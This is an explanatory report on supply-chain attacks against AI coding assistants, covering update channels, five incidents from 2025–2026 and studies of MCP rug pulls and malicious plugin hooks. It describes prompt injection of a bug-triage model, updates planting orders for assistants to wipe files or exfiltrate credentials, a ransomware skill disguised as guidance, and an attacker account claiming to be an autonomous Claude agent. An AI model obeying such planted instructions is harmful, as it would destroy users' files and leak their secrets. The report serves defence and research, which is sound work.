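# Supply-chain attacks on AI assistant updates: pinned sources, human approval and diff review as defences

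## The parts of an AI assistant and how each is updated

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a supplier's component, build tool or download service that thousands of organisations rely on. The supplier's normal deliveries then spread the compromise to them, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. In the best-known example, from 2020, intruders added malicious code to updates of SolarWinds' network-management program, Orion, and about 18,000 organisations installed it.

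Updates are a good way to deliver an attack because users decide only once, when they install a program, that its maker is honest and competent. Every later version relies on that decision and often arrives in the background, so the attacker never has to contact the user. Even cautious users have a reason to accept updates quickly, since updates also fix security holes. AI assistants have the same problem. In July 2025, an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, contained an outsider's instructions to wipe users' files.

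The parts of an AI assistant come from different people and are updated by different routes, so the assistant has no single version, and a check on one route can miss a change that arrives by another. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states this as a theorem. Chu divides an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools) into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. That result probably depends partly on how Chu draws the layers, but it is still a good reason to list the parts before discussing any defence.

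The running example is Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer types a request in ordinary English, and Claude Code reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI work in much the same way.

### The parts and their update channels

Suppose a developer asks the assistant to fix a failing test. The *model*, the trained neural network that produces the text, runs on the provider's computers. The *harness*, a program on the developer's own machine, sends the model the request with some context and carries out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or rerunning the test. An editor extension does the same inside a code editor.

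The context starts with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's first message. *Instruction files* come next. These are plain-text files, with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which developers record build commands and team rules. Claude Code also loads *stored memory*, notes that the assistant wrote for itself in earlier sessions. At the start of a conversation, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever comes first.

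The remaining parts extend what the assistant can do:

- A *dependency* is a piece of outside software that a program needs in order to run. On Alpine Linux, for instance, Claude Code needs a separate search tool called ripgrep.
- An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Each tool presents itself to the model through a *tool definition*: its name, a description and a list of the arguments it accepts.
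- A *skill* is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that the assistant loads to do a particular kind of task.
- A *lifecycle hook* is a setting that makes the harness run a command when a certain event occurs, without asking the model. A hook might tidy up the formatting of every file after an edit.

The table shows how each part changes. An *update channel* is the route by which a new version reaches the user.

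| Part | Who can change it | Update channel | Is the user told? | Version to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider | Provider's own servers | Through announcements; there is no download to notice | A model name, but no file to compare |
| System prompt | Provider; the user can add text at launch | Harness release or provider's servers | Not normally | Seldom one of its own |
| Harness or editor extension | Provider | Provider's servers, package registries, extension marketplaces | Standard installs update in the background | Yes, such as 2.1.211 |
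| Dependencies | Their authors | Package registries, or inside the harness release | Not normally | Yes, one per package |
| MCP server | Whoever publishes or runs it | Package registry, or the operator's own servers | Tools can change in the middle of a session | Sometimes for the server, seldom for a tool definition |
| Skill | Its author; the marketplace operator | Plugin marketplace, registry, Git repository, copying by hand | A notice after an automatic plugin update; otherwise it varies | The plugin's version, if its author sets one |
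| Lifecycle hook | User, employer, plugin authors, anyone who can edit a shared project | Settings files and plugins | A trust question per folder in interactive use, none in scripted runs | None of its own |
| Instruction files | User, colleagues, employer | Shared project files, central management | The user can list the loaded files | The project's edit history, if there is one |
| Stored memory | The assistant, the user, other programs on the machine | The assistant's own writing during sessions | A short message such as "Saved 2 memories" | A modification time at most |

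Of the parts in the table, the harness is the easiest to track because users can check its version number. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default checks for updates at startup and periodically while running, installs them in the background and switches to the new version at the next start. This is convenient, but it happens silently. Users who install through Homebrew or a Linux package manager have to update by hand unless they set up automatic updates.

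Skills, hooks and MCP servers often arrive together in a *plugin*, a bundle that the user installs in one step from a marketplace. A plugin update can therefore change several of the components in the table at once. Anthropic turns automatic plugin updates on for most of its official marketplaces and off for third-party ones. The user sees a notice after an automatic update, when the harness has already replaced the files on disk. The running session keeps the old version, and the next session loads the new one without asking the user for approval.

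MCP servers can change during a session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code accepts a message that lets a connected server change its tools, prompts and resources without the user disconnecting. If the server runs on someone else's computer, its operator can also rewrite the code behind a tool without sending anything new to the user's machine for a scanner to examine.

In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run the hooks in settings files until the user accepts a dialog asking whether to trust the folder. A scripted session has no such dialog, and Anthropic warns that hooks in a project's shared settings will then run even in a folder the user has never trusted. Companies that run assistants automatically over other people's code face this risk.

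A version number is only a label, and the person who sets it may be the attacker. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, if a plugin author sets a version number, existing users receive an update only when the author changes that number. If the author edits the plugin without changing the number, new and existing users can have different text under the same label, such as 1.0.0. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe AI projects whose labels are hard to compare because they use build numbers such as b7824 or a "latest" tag that points to different versions over time. Security tools that expect ordinary version numbers then miss vulnerable copies and flag safe ones.

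### Why plain text matters as much as code

Changing what ordinary software does requires changing its code or settings, but an AI assistant also follows instructions written in prose. A new sentence in a skill or an instruction file can change the assistant's behaviour without any change to its code. Tool definitions can also change its behaviour. The model reads a tool's description as trusted context, as Yang and colleagues put it, so a deceptive description can steer the assistant even in a task that has little to do with the tool.

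*Skill-Inject* (2026) includes an example of a skill that gives sensible advice on organising Python projects but also contains a ransomware attack. The attack is written as one of the skill's guidelines and presented as a security measure. It instructs the assistant to encrypt the user's files, send passwords to an outsider and delete the unencrypted originals.

Security scanners mostly look for bad code, so text like this gets past them. *SkillGate* (2026) adds that a code dependency runs only when something calls it, whereas a skill shapes behaviour as soon as it enters the model's context. This second point is weaker, because packages can also run a script during installation, as Claude Code's own npm package does to put its program file in place. In addition, a skill's full text enters the context only when the user invokes the skill or the model judges it relevant.

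Anthropic tells users that Claude treats instruction files as context and may not follow them, especially when they are vague or contradict one another. The same is presumably true of instructions written by an attacker. A hook is more reliable because the harness runs it whatever the model does. This difference may partly explain why attackers seldom rely on text alone. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes a set of confirmed malicious skills, 91% of which combined injected instructions with conventional malware. An attack can also depend on both text and settings. Cursor, up to version 1.7, loaded a project's rule files automatically, and where the configuration was permissive, an outsider could use those files to get commands run on the developer's machine.

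The other difference is what the assistant can access. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the same injected instruction in two settings. In a chat system it may produce misleading text, but in an agent with tools it can lead to unauthorised code execution, stolen data or irreversible actions. Coding assistants belong to the second group because they read files, run commands, browse the web and rewrite code with little supervision. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) counts more than 30 documented vulnerabilities in the major ones.

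Any malicious program has this reach, since software generally runs with the permissions of the person who started it. Anthropic states, for example, that a command hook can modify or delete any file the user's account can access. But password theft is harder to notice in an assistant than in a calculator app, because an assistant normally opens configuration files, runs commands and contacts outside services.

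Memory can delay the effects of an attack. In one of Chu's scenarios, an assistant reads a hostile document during a routine search, the document corrupts its long-term memory, and the effect appears weeks later in an unrelated session. A bad update could also corrupt memory, and reinstalling the harness would not repair it, because that replaces the program but not the assistant's saved notes.

### Where an attacker can stand

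What an attacker can alter depends on which supplier the attacker has become, or has robbed.

**A dependency's author** controls one package and whatever runs it. Once the package runs on the developer's machine, it can usually write to the user's folders, where Claude Code keeps personal instruction files, hook settings and memory. Yang and colleagues mention gateway libraries, which pass requests from an application to various model providers, so malicious code in one of them is in the path of every request. The attacker can't reach the model on the provider's servers but may be able to change what it receives. The author may not have been hostile at first, and may not even be the original author. In 2024 a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and a researcher caught it soon after release.

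Someone who steals a publishing credential can do whatever its owner could until somebody notices and revokes it. The registry treats the thief's uploads like any others from that account. A credential for a small package gives the thief control of that package, while one from the team that releases the assistant may give control of the harness itself and access to every user who has automatic updates switched on. One stolen credential can also lead to the theft of others. In September 2025, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of more than 500 of their other packages.

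A Claude Code marketplace is a catalogue that lists each plugin's name and the location to fetch it from. Its operator may never touch a plugin's code, but can change the location and send users to different software under the same name, without the plugin's author knowing. Catalogue entries can also include hooks and MCP server settings. Anthropic reserves the names of its official marketplaces and blocks obvious imitations, which makes it harder for a stranger to pose as Anthropic. These measures do little to protect users if the operator of a marketplace they chose to add later turns dishonest or sells the marketplace.

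**An insider at the provider** can tamper with more parts than any other attacker, including the model, the system prompt, the harness and the official marketplace. The user also has the fewest ways to detect this tampering, because the model and perhaps part of the system prompt never leave the provider's servers, and an insider's harness release arrives through the official channel with the expected version number.

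Two other positions require little of an attacker. The operator of a remote MCP server can change its tools at any time. Anyone who can edit a shared project can change its instruction files and hooks, and every colleague who fetches the latest copy receives those changes.

### Registries, hashes, lockfiles and diffs

The defences in later sections rely on a few everyday tools of software development.

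A *registry* is a public service from which people download packages, extensions or tools by name. The largest for JavaScript is npm. A developer who asks npm for `@anthropic-ai/claude-code@latest` receives the version that Anthropic's account most recently labelled "latest". The request contains no version number, so the same command can fetch different code on different days.

A *content hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. With SHA-256, a common method, the word `hello` gives a fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba, while `Hello` gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anthropic publishes a SHA-256 hash for every program file in each Claude Code release, and a user can compare it with the hash of an installed copy. A match means that the copy is the file Anthropic listed, but it doesn't show that the file is safe, because an attacker inside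 the release process could publish the hash of a malicious file.

A *lockfile* records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every dependency. Suppose a project accepts version 1.4 or later of a package called `date-tools`, and the installer picks 1.4.2. The lockfile records that version and its hash. A colleague who installs from that lockfile next month gets the identical file or an error message, even if an attacker has since published 1.4.3. A lockfile is one kind of *pin*, a setting that accepts only a named source, version or hash.

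A *diff* lists exactly what differs between two versions. By convention a minus sign marks a line that has gone and a plus sign a line that is new. Anthropic's guide for marketplace operators includes a small skill for reviewing code, a few lines of English long. An invented update to it might give this diff:

```
  Potential bugs or edge cases
- Security concerns
+ Security concerns, except in third-party code
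  Performance issues
```

A malware scanner would find no code here to flag. The developer would still receive code reviews, but the reviews would no longer include warnings about third-party code.

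## Attacks that reached assistants through official updates

Between July 2025 and October 2026, attackers got unauthorised code into at least five updates that developers received through normal channels. Three were for the AI coding assistants Amazon Q, Cline and Claude Code. The other two were for Trivy and Nx Console, editor extensions that are not assistants, but the Trivy update contained instructions for any assistant it found on the machine, and the Nx Console update tried to steal an assistant's settings.

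The attackers wanted to do two kinds of harm. With *ordinary malware*, the attacker's own code copies passwords or opens a backdoor. With a *hijacked assistant*, the update changes what the assistant does, for instance by adding a written instruction to delete files, which the assistant would then carry out with its own tools and permissions.

| Update | Available | Known exposure | What was meant to act |
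|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0 | July 2025 | No figure from Amazon | The assistant, on written orders |
| Cline 2.3.0 | 17 February 2026, about 8 hours | No figure from Cline | An extra installation step |
| Trivy extension 1.8.12 and 1.8.13 | From 27 February 2026, about 34 hours | No published figure | Up to five assistants, on written orders |
| Nx Console 18.95.0 | 18 May 2026, 18 minutes on one marketplace and 36 on another | 28 installs and 41 downloads, but about 6,000 activations | The attacker's code |
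| Claude Code extension 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, from Cursor's marketplace | 29 October 2026, about 11 hours | At most 5,000 users | The attacker's code |

### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant available as an editor extension and as a command-line program that users download from npm. The attack on it began with a different AI system, Anthropic's Claude. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job on GitHub, where they keep their code, to have Claude read and sort every new bug report. Claude could run commands while doing this.

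Anyone with a GitHub account can file a bug report, so a stranger could try *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in text that a model is only supposed to process, hoping the model will obey them. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the job that ran Claude on these reports had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker who got Claude to run commands could tamper with that storage and reach the publishing credentials.

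The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan went public on 9 February. It then removed the job within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but mistakenly left one exposed npm credential active. Eight days later, somebody used that credential to publish Cline 2.3.0.

The new version added one line, which made npm also install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. The line affected anyone who installed or updated the command-line program from npm between 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February and 11:23 a.m. that day, when Cline finished publishing a clean version and cancelled the credential. Cline's editor extensions were not affected. Cline had correctly replaced the credentials for two of its three extension marketplaces, and the third used separate credentials that the weakness had never exposed.

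Cline does not say how many people downloaded the bad version. It says it checked every release from 21 December to 17 February on all four of its update channels and found no other unauthorised releases.

Cline calls the effect on users low and the added software benign. That assessment is reasonable but incomplete. The assistant's own program was identical to the one in the previous release, and Cline found no sign of stolen data, but users who had chosen one AI agent now had two on their machines. The added line installed whatever version of OpenClaw was newest, so users also received code from a second group of developers they had never decided to trust. An attacker could have used the same credential just as easily to publish a password stealer.

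The attack had an ordinary effect, since it did not change how Cline behaved, but its cause was more unusual. Cline concluded that letting a model with command access read text from strangers on a build machine is equivalent to giving every GitHub user command access to that machine.

### Nx Console

Nx Console is an editor extension for Nx, a tool for building large software projects. It was installed on more than 2.2 million developer machines, according to Daily Security Review's *Nx Console VS Code Extension Poisoned to Steal 1Password, AWS Keys* (2026).

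The attacker got in through an earlier supply-chain attack. Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, traces it to 11 May 2026, when an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a JavaScript project. An Nx contributor working on an unrelated project installed one of them 77 minutes after it was published. That project had a rule against packages less than a week old, but its installer was too old to support the rule and ignored it without warning.

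The malicious package stole the contributor's GitHub token, a string of characters that lets a program act as the account owner, and began using it within 74 seconds. Over the following days, the attacker changed and deleted things in Nx's GitHub projects. The audit log recorded these actions, but nobody at Nx was watching it.

On 18 May the attacker published Nx Console 18.95.0 as that contributor. Nx allowed any core contributor to release the extension alone. It had begun to require a second person's approval for its main products but had not extended the rule to the extension. Microsoft's automatic checks, which included a basic malware scan, let the upload through.

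The update was available on Microsoft's marketplace, which serves the editor VS Code, from 12:30 to 12:48 UTC, the 18 minutes that reports of the attack usually mention. It was also available from 12:33 to 13:09 on Open VSX, an independent registry that supplies other editors. Some accounts give 11 minutes, counting from when a maintainer learned of the release.

The difference between the two marketplaces arose because only Microsoft automatically emails publishers about every upload. A maintainer who was not expecting a release happened to read the email straight away, but thought to check Open VSX only after dealing with Microsoft's marketplace. Hsu acknowledges that none of the company's own systems detected the attack.

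It is unclear how many people received the update. Microsoft counted 28 installs, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. Nx's own statistics show about 6,000 activations, or times the malicious version started in an editor. One person can account for several activations, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates to existing installations. If so, it leaves out the people whom automatic updates put at risk, and a low install count is poor evidence that such an attack was small. Nx told everyone who had automatic updates on during those 39 minutes to assume they had been compromised.

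The malware ran as soon as the extension started. It searched for credentials for GitHub, npm, cloud services and the password manager 1Password, sent what it found to the attacker by several routes, and left a backdoor. Daily Security Review lists Claude Code's configuration among its targets. The malware stole from the assistant's users, but nothing in these accounts indicates that it changed how Claude Code behaved.

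Halting Problems' *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromise* (2026) attributes the loss of about 3,800 internal GitHub repositories to the theft. According to the security company Corgea (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the case to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 27 May.

### The Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. It also supports many extensions, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Users get these from Cursor's own marketplace, which takes its extensions from Open VSX and caches copies for faster downloads.

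The attacker's route to that cache began at Fireworks, a supplier that Cursor used for training and running models, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* of 13 November 2026. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from users' sessions with its coding agent, which Cursor was allowed to use for training. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker copied the records.

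A few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. These let the attacker get into several online services that Cursor's staff used and find more credentials there. One credential from Cursor's internal data allowed the attacker to write directly to the marketplace's cache.

Somebody swapped the copy of the extension that Cursor distributed, much as a dishonest marketplace operator might. The original on Open VSX was clean throughout. The attacker needed nothing from Anthropic and did not publish a release in the usual sense.

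OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), written the morning after the attack, reported that the malicious version had come from Open VSX and considered whether someone had compromised an Anthropic employee's account. Cursor's later investigation contradicts this. The tampered file carried Anthropic's name and a plausible version number, so its label did not show where in the supply chain the substitution had happened.

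OpenSourceMalware found that only one file differed from the normal extension. The attacker had added 66 lines before the genuine code, and the bundled Claude Code program was the official one. A developer using the extension would have noticed no change in the assistant's answers.

The tampered copies, labelled 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, were available on 29 October from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 people might have received one. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Cursor Claude Code extension backdoor means* that Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so users could receive a tampered copy without requesting it.

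The added code tried to let the attacker log in to the machine through SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of authorised keys, tried to turn on the login service and tried to keep a connection open to the attacker's server. According to Cursor's *Security notice — malicious version of Anthropic.claude-code (2.1.313)*, the attacker could not have logged in to most machines, because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on the service there and the code contained errors.

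The rest of the attack worked. The extension sent the attacker the user's name, Git email address, public internet address, details of the machine and the names of its environment variables (program settings that often include passwords). It also installed scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension. Cursor cut the connection by having the attacker's server taken offline.

The attack did not affect Cursor's own editor, which the company ships from a separate code-hosting system that the attacker never reached. The problem for users was in another company's extension inside the editor.

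### Amazon Q

In the three cases above, attackers used an assistant, or a tool alongside one, to deliver their code. In the July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, the attacker instead wanted the assistant itself to wipe users' files.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, develops the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer as open source. Anyone can read the code and suggest changes, but adding them to the project requires the right credentials. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the extension's build system used a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. An outsider got access to the token and added malicious code to the project, which the release process then automatically included in version 1.84.0.

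Amazon's own build and release system produced the harmful version and sent it out under Amazon's name, so the attacker didn't need to steal a marketplace password or imitate Amazon. To users, it was a genuine update.

The attacker's code did no damage. AWS inspected it and concluded that a syntax error by the attacker had prevented it from changing anything on customers' systems. AWS does not say in its bulletin of 23 July how many people installed the compromised version or how long it was available. It withdrew that version, cancelled the token and released version 1.85.0.

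AWS still told users to remove every copy of 1.84.0, including versions that other developers had built from it, because they all contained the harmful code. It also published the release's content hash, which companies can use to search their machines for copies.

AWS does not credit any safeguard with stopping the attack. The token was too powerful and the release process had no further checks, so the outcome depended on whether the attacker had typed the code correctly. Even a working version might not have wiped many machines, because the code would have had to start the assistant successfully and the model would have had to comply with a request to destroy its user's files. The attack is good evidence that an outsider can put instructions to an assistant into an official release, but much weaker evidence about whether those instructions would cause damage.

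### Trivy

The other attempt to hijack assistants did run. It came in an update to an editor extension for Trivy, Aqua Security's free program for finding known weaknesses in software. The extension isn't an AI assistant, but developers who install it often have one or more assistants on the same machine, and the attacker wrote the update to target those assistants.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation in late February 2026 and extracted a privileged access token. Stephane Robert's blog post *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (2026), based on the maintainers' audit logs, reports that one automated job ran with the project's own permissions even when a stranger had proposed the change that triggered it. On 27 February somebody proposed a change, closed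 it immediately and obtained the token. By 1 March the attacker had also deleted most of Trivy's past releases and replaced the project's public page with an empty one.

The maintainers think the same actor was behind a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. According to the blog, no human carried out the attack. That may be right, and the account did attack seven projects in about a week, but the description came from the attacker, who had reason to invent it.

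The attacker published two versions of the extension on Open VSX, 1.8.12 on 27 February and 1.8.13 the next day. According to the blog, which cites the security company Socket, the added code started any of five AI tools that were present (Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro) and gave them a task. It ran them in their most permissive mode, in which an assistant acts without asking the user.

The task in version 1.8.12 was about 2,000 words long and told the assistant to look for credentials and other sensitive data and send them out through every channel it could find. The second version specified that the assistant should write its findings in a report and upload it to a new repository, using the GitHub program on the user's machine. The attacker seems to have spent the day between the two versions making the stolen data easier to collect.

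Official records broadly support this account but disagree about which versions were affected. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes code designed to use a local AI coding agent to collect and send out sensitive information. It lists only 1.8.12 and says nobody has identified other affected versions. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), which carries a later analysis by Google's open-source security team, lists both versions and says the attacker refined the harmful behaviour in 1.8.13. Google's analysis matches Socket's findings and is probably more reliable.

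The extension was available for about 34 hours, three times as long as the tampered Claude Code and more than fifty times as long as Nx Console on Open VSX. SC Media reported that Aqua removed it and cancelled the token used to publish it. Nobody has published the number of installations.

It is also unclear whether the attack worked. Stephane Robert's blog notes that no public repository with the name in the attacker's instructions has been found. This suggests that the second version achieved little, although a private repository would not appear in a public search. The first version's instructions allowed data to be sent through any channel, so stolen data could have left by a route nobody checked.

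Some evidence suggests that the assistants would have resisted. In the same week, hackerbot-claw tried to manipulate an AI code reviewer at another project, ambient-code, by replacing its CLAUDE.md instruction file with malicious instructions. The reviewer, a Claude model, recognised the attempt, refused and posted a warning. But one refusal by one model doesn't establish how five different products responded to a different text, and an assistant might find a long request for a security inventory more reasonable than an order to fake an approval. Still, unlike a conventional password stealer, the attack depended on programs that sometimes refuse to cooperate.

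### Why confirmed hijackings are fewer

Two of the five updates were meant to hijack an assistant, and neither has a confirmed victim. The harmful code in Amazon Q never ran, and the code in the Trivy extension ran with unknown results. By contrast, ordinary malware delivered through Nx Console stole credentials, and malware delivered through Cursor's marketplace sent details of developers' machines to an attacker.

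Both hijackings used ordinary code to give an assistant a hostile task. Neither altered the model, and in the Trivy case the assistants' own programs were also unchanged. None of the five cases involved a lasting, quiet change to an assistant's judgement, such as code reviews that stop mentioning security problems in third-party code. That possibility is worth taking seriously, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments and from how assistants work.

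Perhaps attackers have little use for manipulating the assistant itself. Whoever tampered with the Claude Code extension had code running inside it and could have interfered with what the assistant was told, but used that access to plant a login key. Aqua's staff had missed some credentials when replacing the stolen ones, and in March the Trivy attackers came back and published a harmful version of the scanner itself. This time, according to Aqua Security, the code searched for credentials directly instead of asking an assistant to do it. An attacker who wants passwords can write a program that reads the files containing them. Going through an assistant adds the risk that the user hasn't installed one or signed in, or that the model declines.

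The other explanation is that subtle attacks may go unnoticed. An investigator can find a new login key or a missing folder, but an assistant that gives slightly worse advice may leave nothing that anyone would think to report. Nx Console's maintainers caught a noisy attack largely because one person read a routine email. They, like most other companies, would probably have missed a subtle one. The count of confirmed hijackings is therefore a minimum, and there is no good way to estimate the true number.

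All five attacks depended on a credential that was stolen or had too many permissions, and each put unauthorised code into something that the user's software accepted as a normal update. Blocking unauthorised releases would therefore have stopped both the written instructions in Amazon Q and Trivy and the malware in Nx Console. A filter that looked only for suspicious English would have found nothing in the three attacks that contained no such instructions.

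## Tools, plugins and skills that change after approval

Tighter control over publishing credentials does not stop an account's rightful owner from publishing a harmful version. The owner can publish a useful tool, wait until people rely on it and then make it harmful, and every check on who may publish will pass.

### How an approval carries over

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to look up meetings and finds an MCP server called `team-calendar` (an invented example). The harness shows the server's one tool, which lists calendar events, and prompts the developer to decide whether to trust the server. The developer chooses to trust it, and the harness stores that decision under the server's name.

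A month later, the publisher adds a sentence to the tool's description, telling the model to include a certain private file with every request. The next time the harness connects, the server sends the new description. The harness checks only that the name `team-calendar` is on its list of approved servers, so it passes the new description to the model, which treats it the same way as the old one. The developer has approved only the old description.

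Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* pointed out in April 2025 that some assistants ask for approval when the user adds a tool, but the server can change the tool's description afterwards. It compared this to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, where a publisher can also win trust first and do harm later. The comparison is fair, but unlike a Python package, a remote server's tool definition usually has no version number and leaves no file on the user's machine. Assistants differ in which changes make them ask for approval again, and a later section compares them.

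Plugins and skills have the same weakness, since an update can add hooks or instructions that the user never saw.

### Rug pulls, stolen accounts and careless changes

A *rug pull* is a harmful change to a tool that users already trust. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, uses the term broadly. In one scenario, an attacker takes over the account behind a calculator tool six months after a developer installed it, and adds instructions to steal cloud credentials. In another, the maintainer of a popular server adds usage reporting that also collects users' secret keys. The catalogue also describes a server whose web address expires, so that an attacker can buy the address and receive all the server's traffic.

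These scenarios call for different defences, so it helps to reserve the term for a publisher who deliberately attacks its users. When an attacker steals a publisher's account, the publisher is also a victim and will normally help to clean up, as Cline and Nx did. Short-lived credentials and a second person's approval make such thefts harder, but they do little against a dishonest publisher. That publisher can approve a malicious release and sign it with a genuine key, and will not want to withdraw it.

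The usage reporting might be plain carelessness by a maintainer who wanted statistics and didn't think about what the reports contain, but the keys still leak. The expired address also starts as carelessness, but it becomes an attack that doesn't require anyone to log in to the publisher's account.

All of these look the same on the user's machine, where the approved name stays the same but what it refers to has changed. Software can't detect the publisher's intent, so a rule that reacts to changes has to react to legitimate ones too. Whether users could tolerate such a rule depends partly on how often tools change.

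### How often MCP servers change

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured this for the public MCP registry. In August 2026 the registry listed 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, the oldest eleven months old. Of the servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan compared each version of a server with the next, 37,160 pairs in all, and looked for differences in the server's description, the software packages listed for users to install, and its *endpoints*, the network addresses where a remote server can be reached.

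| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in description, packages or endpoints | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Endpoint moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan counts a change as silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes, which includes every rewritten description. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten their description, and most of those publishers were presumably just improving their advertising. The 40.6% figure is therefore good evidence that change is common but a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

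Moves to a different host are rarer and more worrying. A client that follows the listing will send its requests, and any private data in them, to a different computer. The protocol does not notify the user. Kraishan thinks most of these moves are routine, such as when a publisher changes hosting companies, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, and three quarters had changed within about a week. Kraishan infers that the server a typical user reviews at installation had already changed the same day.

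When a publisher changes a description an hour after launch, almost no one has had time to install the server. Such early changes look more like corrections than rug pulls, which need time for the server to gain users. Users need to know how often a server changes after they approve it, but the registry doesn't record when they approved it.

The census could not measure changes to tool definitions, like the one in the calendar example. The registry's format has no field for tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 records contains one. A server sends its definitions directly to the client when they connect. If the publisher of `team-calendar` rewrote the tool's description but left the registry entry alone, Kraishan's method would count the server as unchanged. The true rate of change is therefore probably higher than 51.1%.

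Kraishan examined tool definitions at a single point in time, extracting 69,027 from the servers' published source code. A search of 14,353 servers found no hidden instructions to the model. This is fairly reassuring about crude attacks, but it is weaker evidence about subtle ones, because the search relied on known patterns of wording and a remote server can send text that differs from its public code.

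### Why frequent change is not proof of malice

The same scan looked for security weaknesses in the servers' code. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of at least one high-severity finding. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so this does not mean "three times as likely". If 10% of the other servers had such a finding, about 25% of the servers with silent changes would have one.

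Most of the high-severity findings concerned servers that were open to network connections without proper access checks. That is a typical careless default, and a publisher planning a rug pull would not need it. When Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real, although the figure for open servers was 71%.

The comparison also doesn't adjust for a project's size or age. Elsewhere in the study, larger and older projects had more high-severity findings, and older projects have also had more time to change their listings. Kraishan attributes both silent changes and security weaknesses to loosely run projects, which seems right. Frequent changes are therefore an easy way to decide which servers to inspect first, but a poor reason to accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

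Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions with every version, publish the differences in machine-readable form, and require fresh consent when an endpoint moves to a new host. These changes would help with honest publishers and many careless ones. A dishonest operator could still register one definition and send another, so the client also has to compare what it receives with what the user approved.

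### New hooks in an old plugin

An attack that rewrites a tool description works only if the model acts on the description, but a lifecycle hook runs whatever the model does. In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a plugin update adds a malicious hook.

The imagined attacker publishes a harmless plugin on a public marketplace and later releases an update, under the same name, that adds or changes a hook. The attacker controls the plugin's public description and hook settings, but has no access to the user's machine, exploits no bug in the harness, sends the model no instructions and can't force anyone to install anything.

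The researchers wrote 40 test cases covering ten aims, such as stealing credentials and altering source code. They ran each case on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five models, for a total of 1,000 runs, all in disposable environments with fake data. They used a separate check for the intended effect on the machine, so a hook that started but achieved nothing did not count.

The attack fully succeeded in 770 runs, or 77.0%. It partly succeeded in another 34, which the researchers counted as failures. Success ranged from 52.5% on Claude Code to 92.5% on Hermes, and no harness explicitly blocked a run. Attacks that needed a continuing connection to the attacker succeeded least often, averaging 41.7% across the harnesses. Li and colleagues attribute this to restrictions on network and file access, which suggests that ordinary isolation already gives some protection.

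The 77% success rate applies only once the update is installed. The researchers did not measure how many people would install the plugin or accept its update, so the figure is not the share of users whom such an attack would reach. By default, Claude Code doesn't automatically fetch plugin updates from third-party marketplaces. Hooks exist to run commands, so a high success rate partly shows that they work as designed. The more important result is that, in a demonstration on Claude Code, a trusted plugin gained three new hooks and the harness loaded them without prompting the user for approval.

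The attack success rate was identical across models on Codex CLI and nearly identical on OpenClaw and Claude Code. It varied more on the other four harnesses, largely because some hooks run only when the model uses a particular tool, and models differ in which tools they choose. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can't stop a hook's command if the model never sees it.

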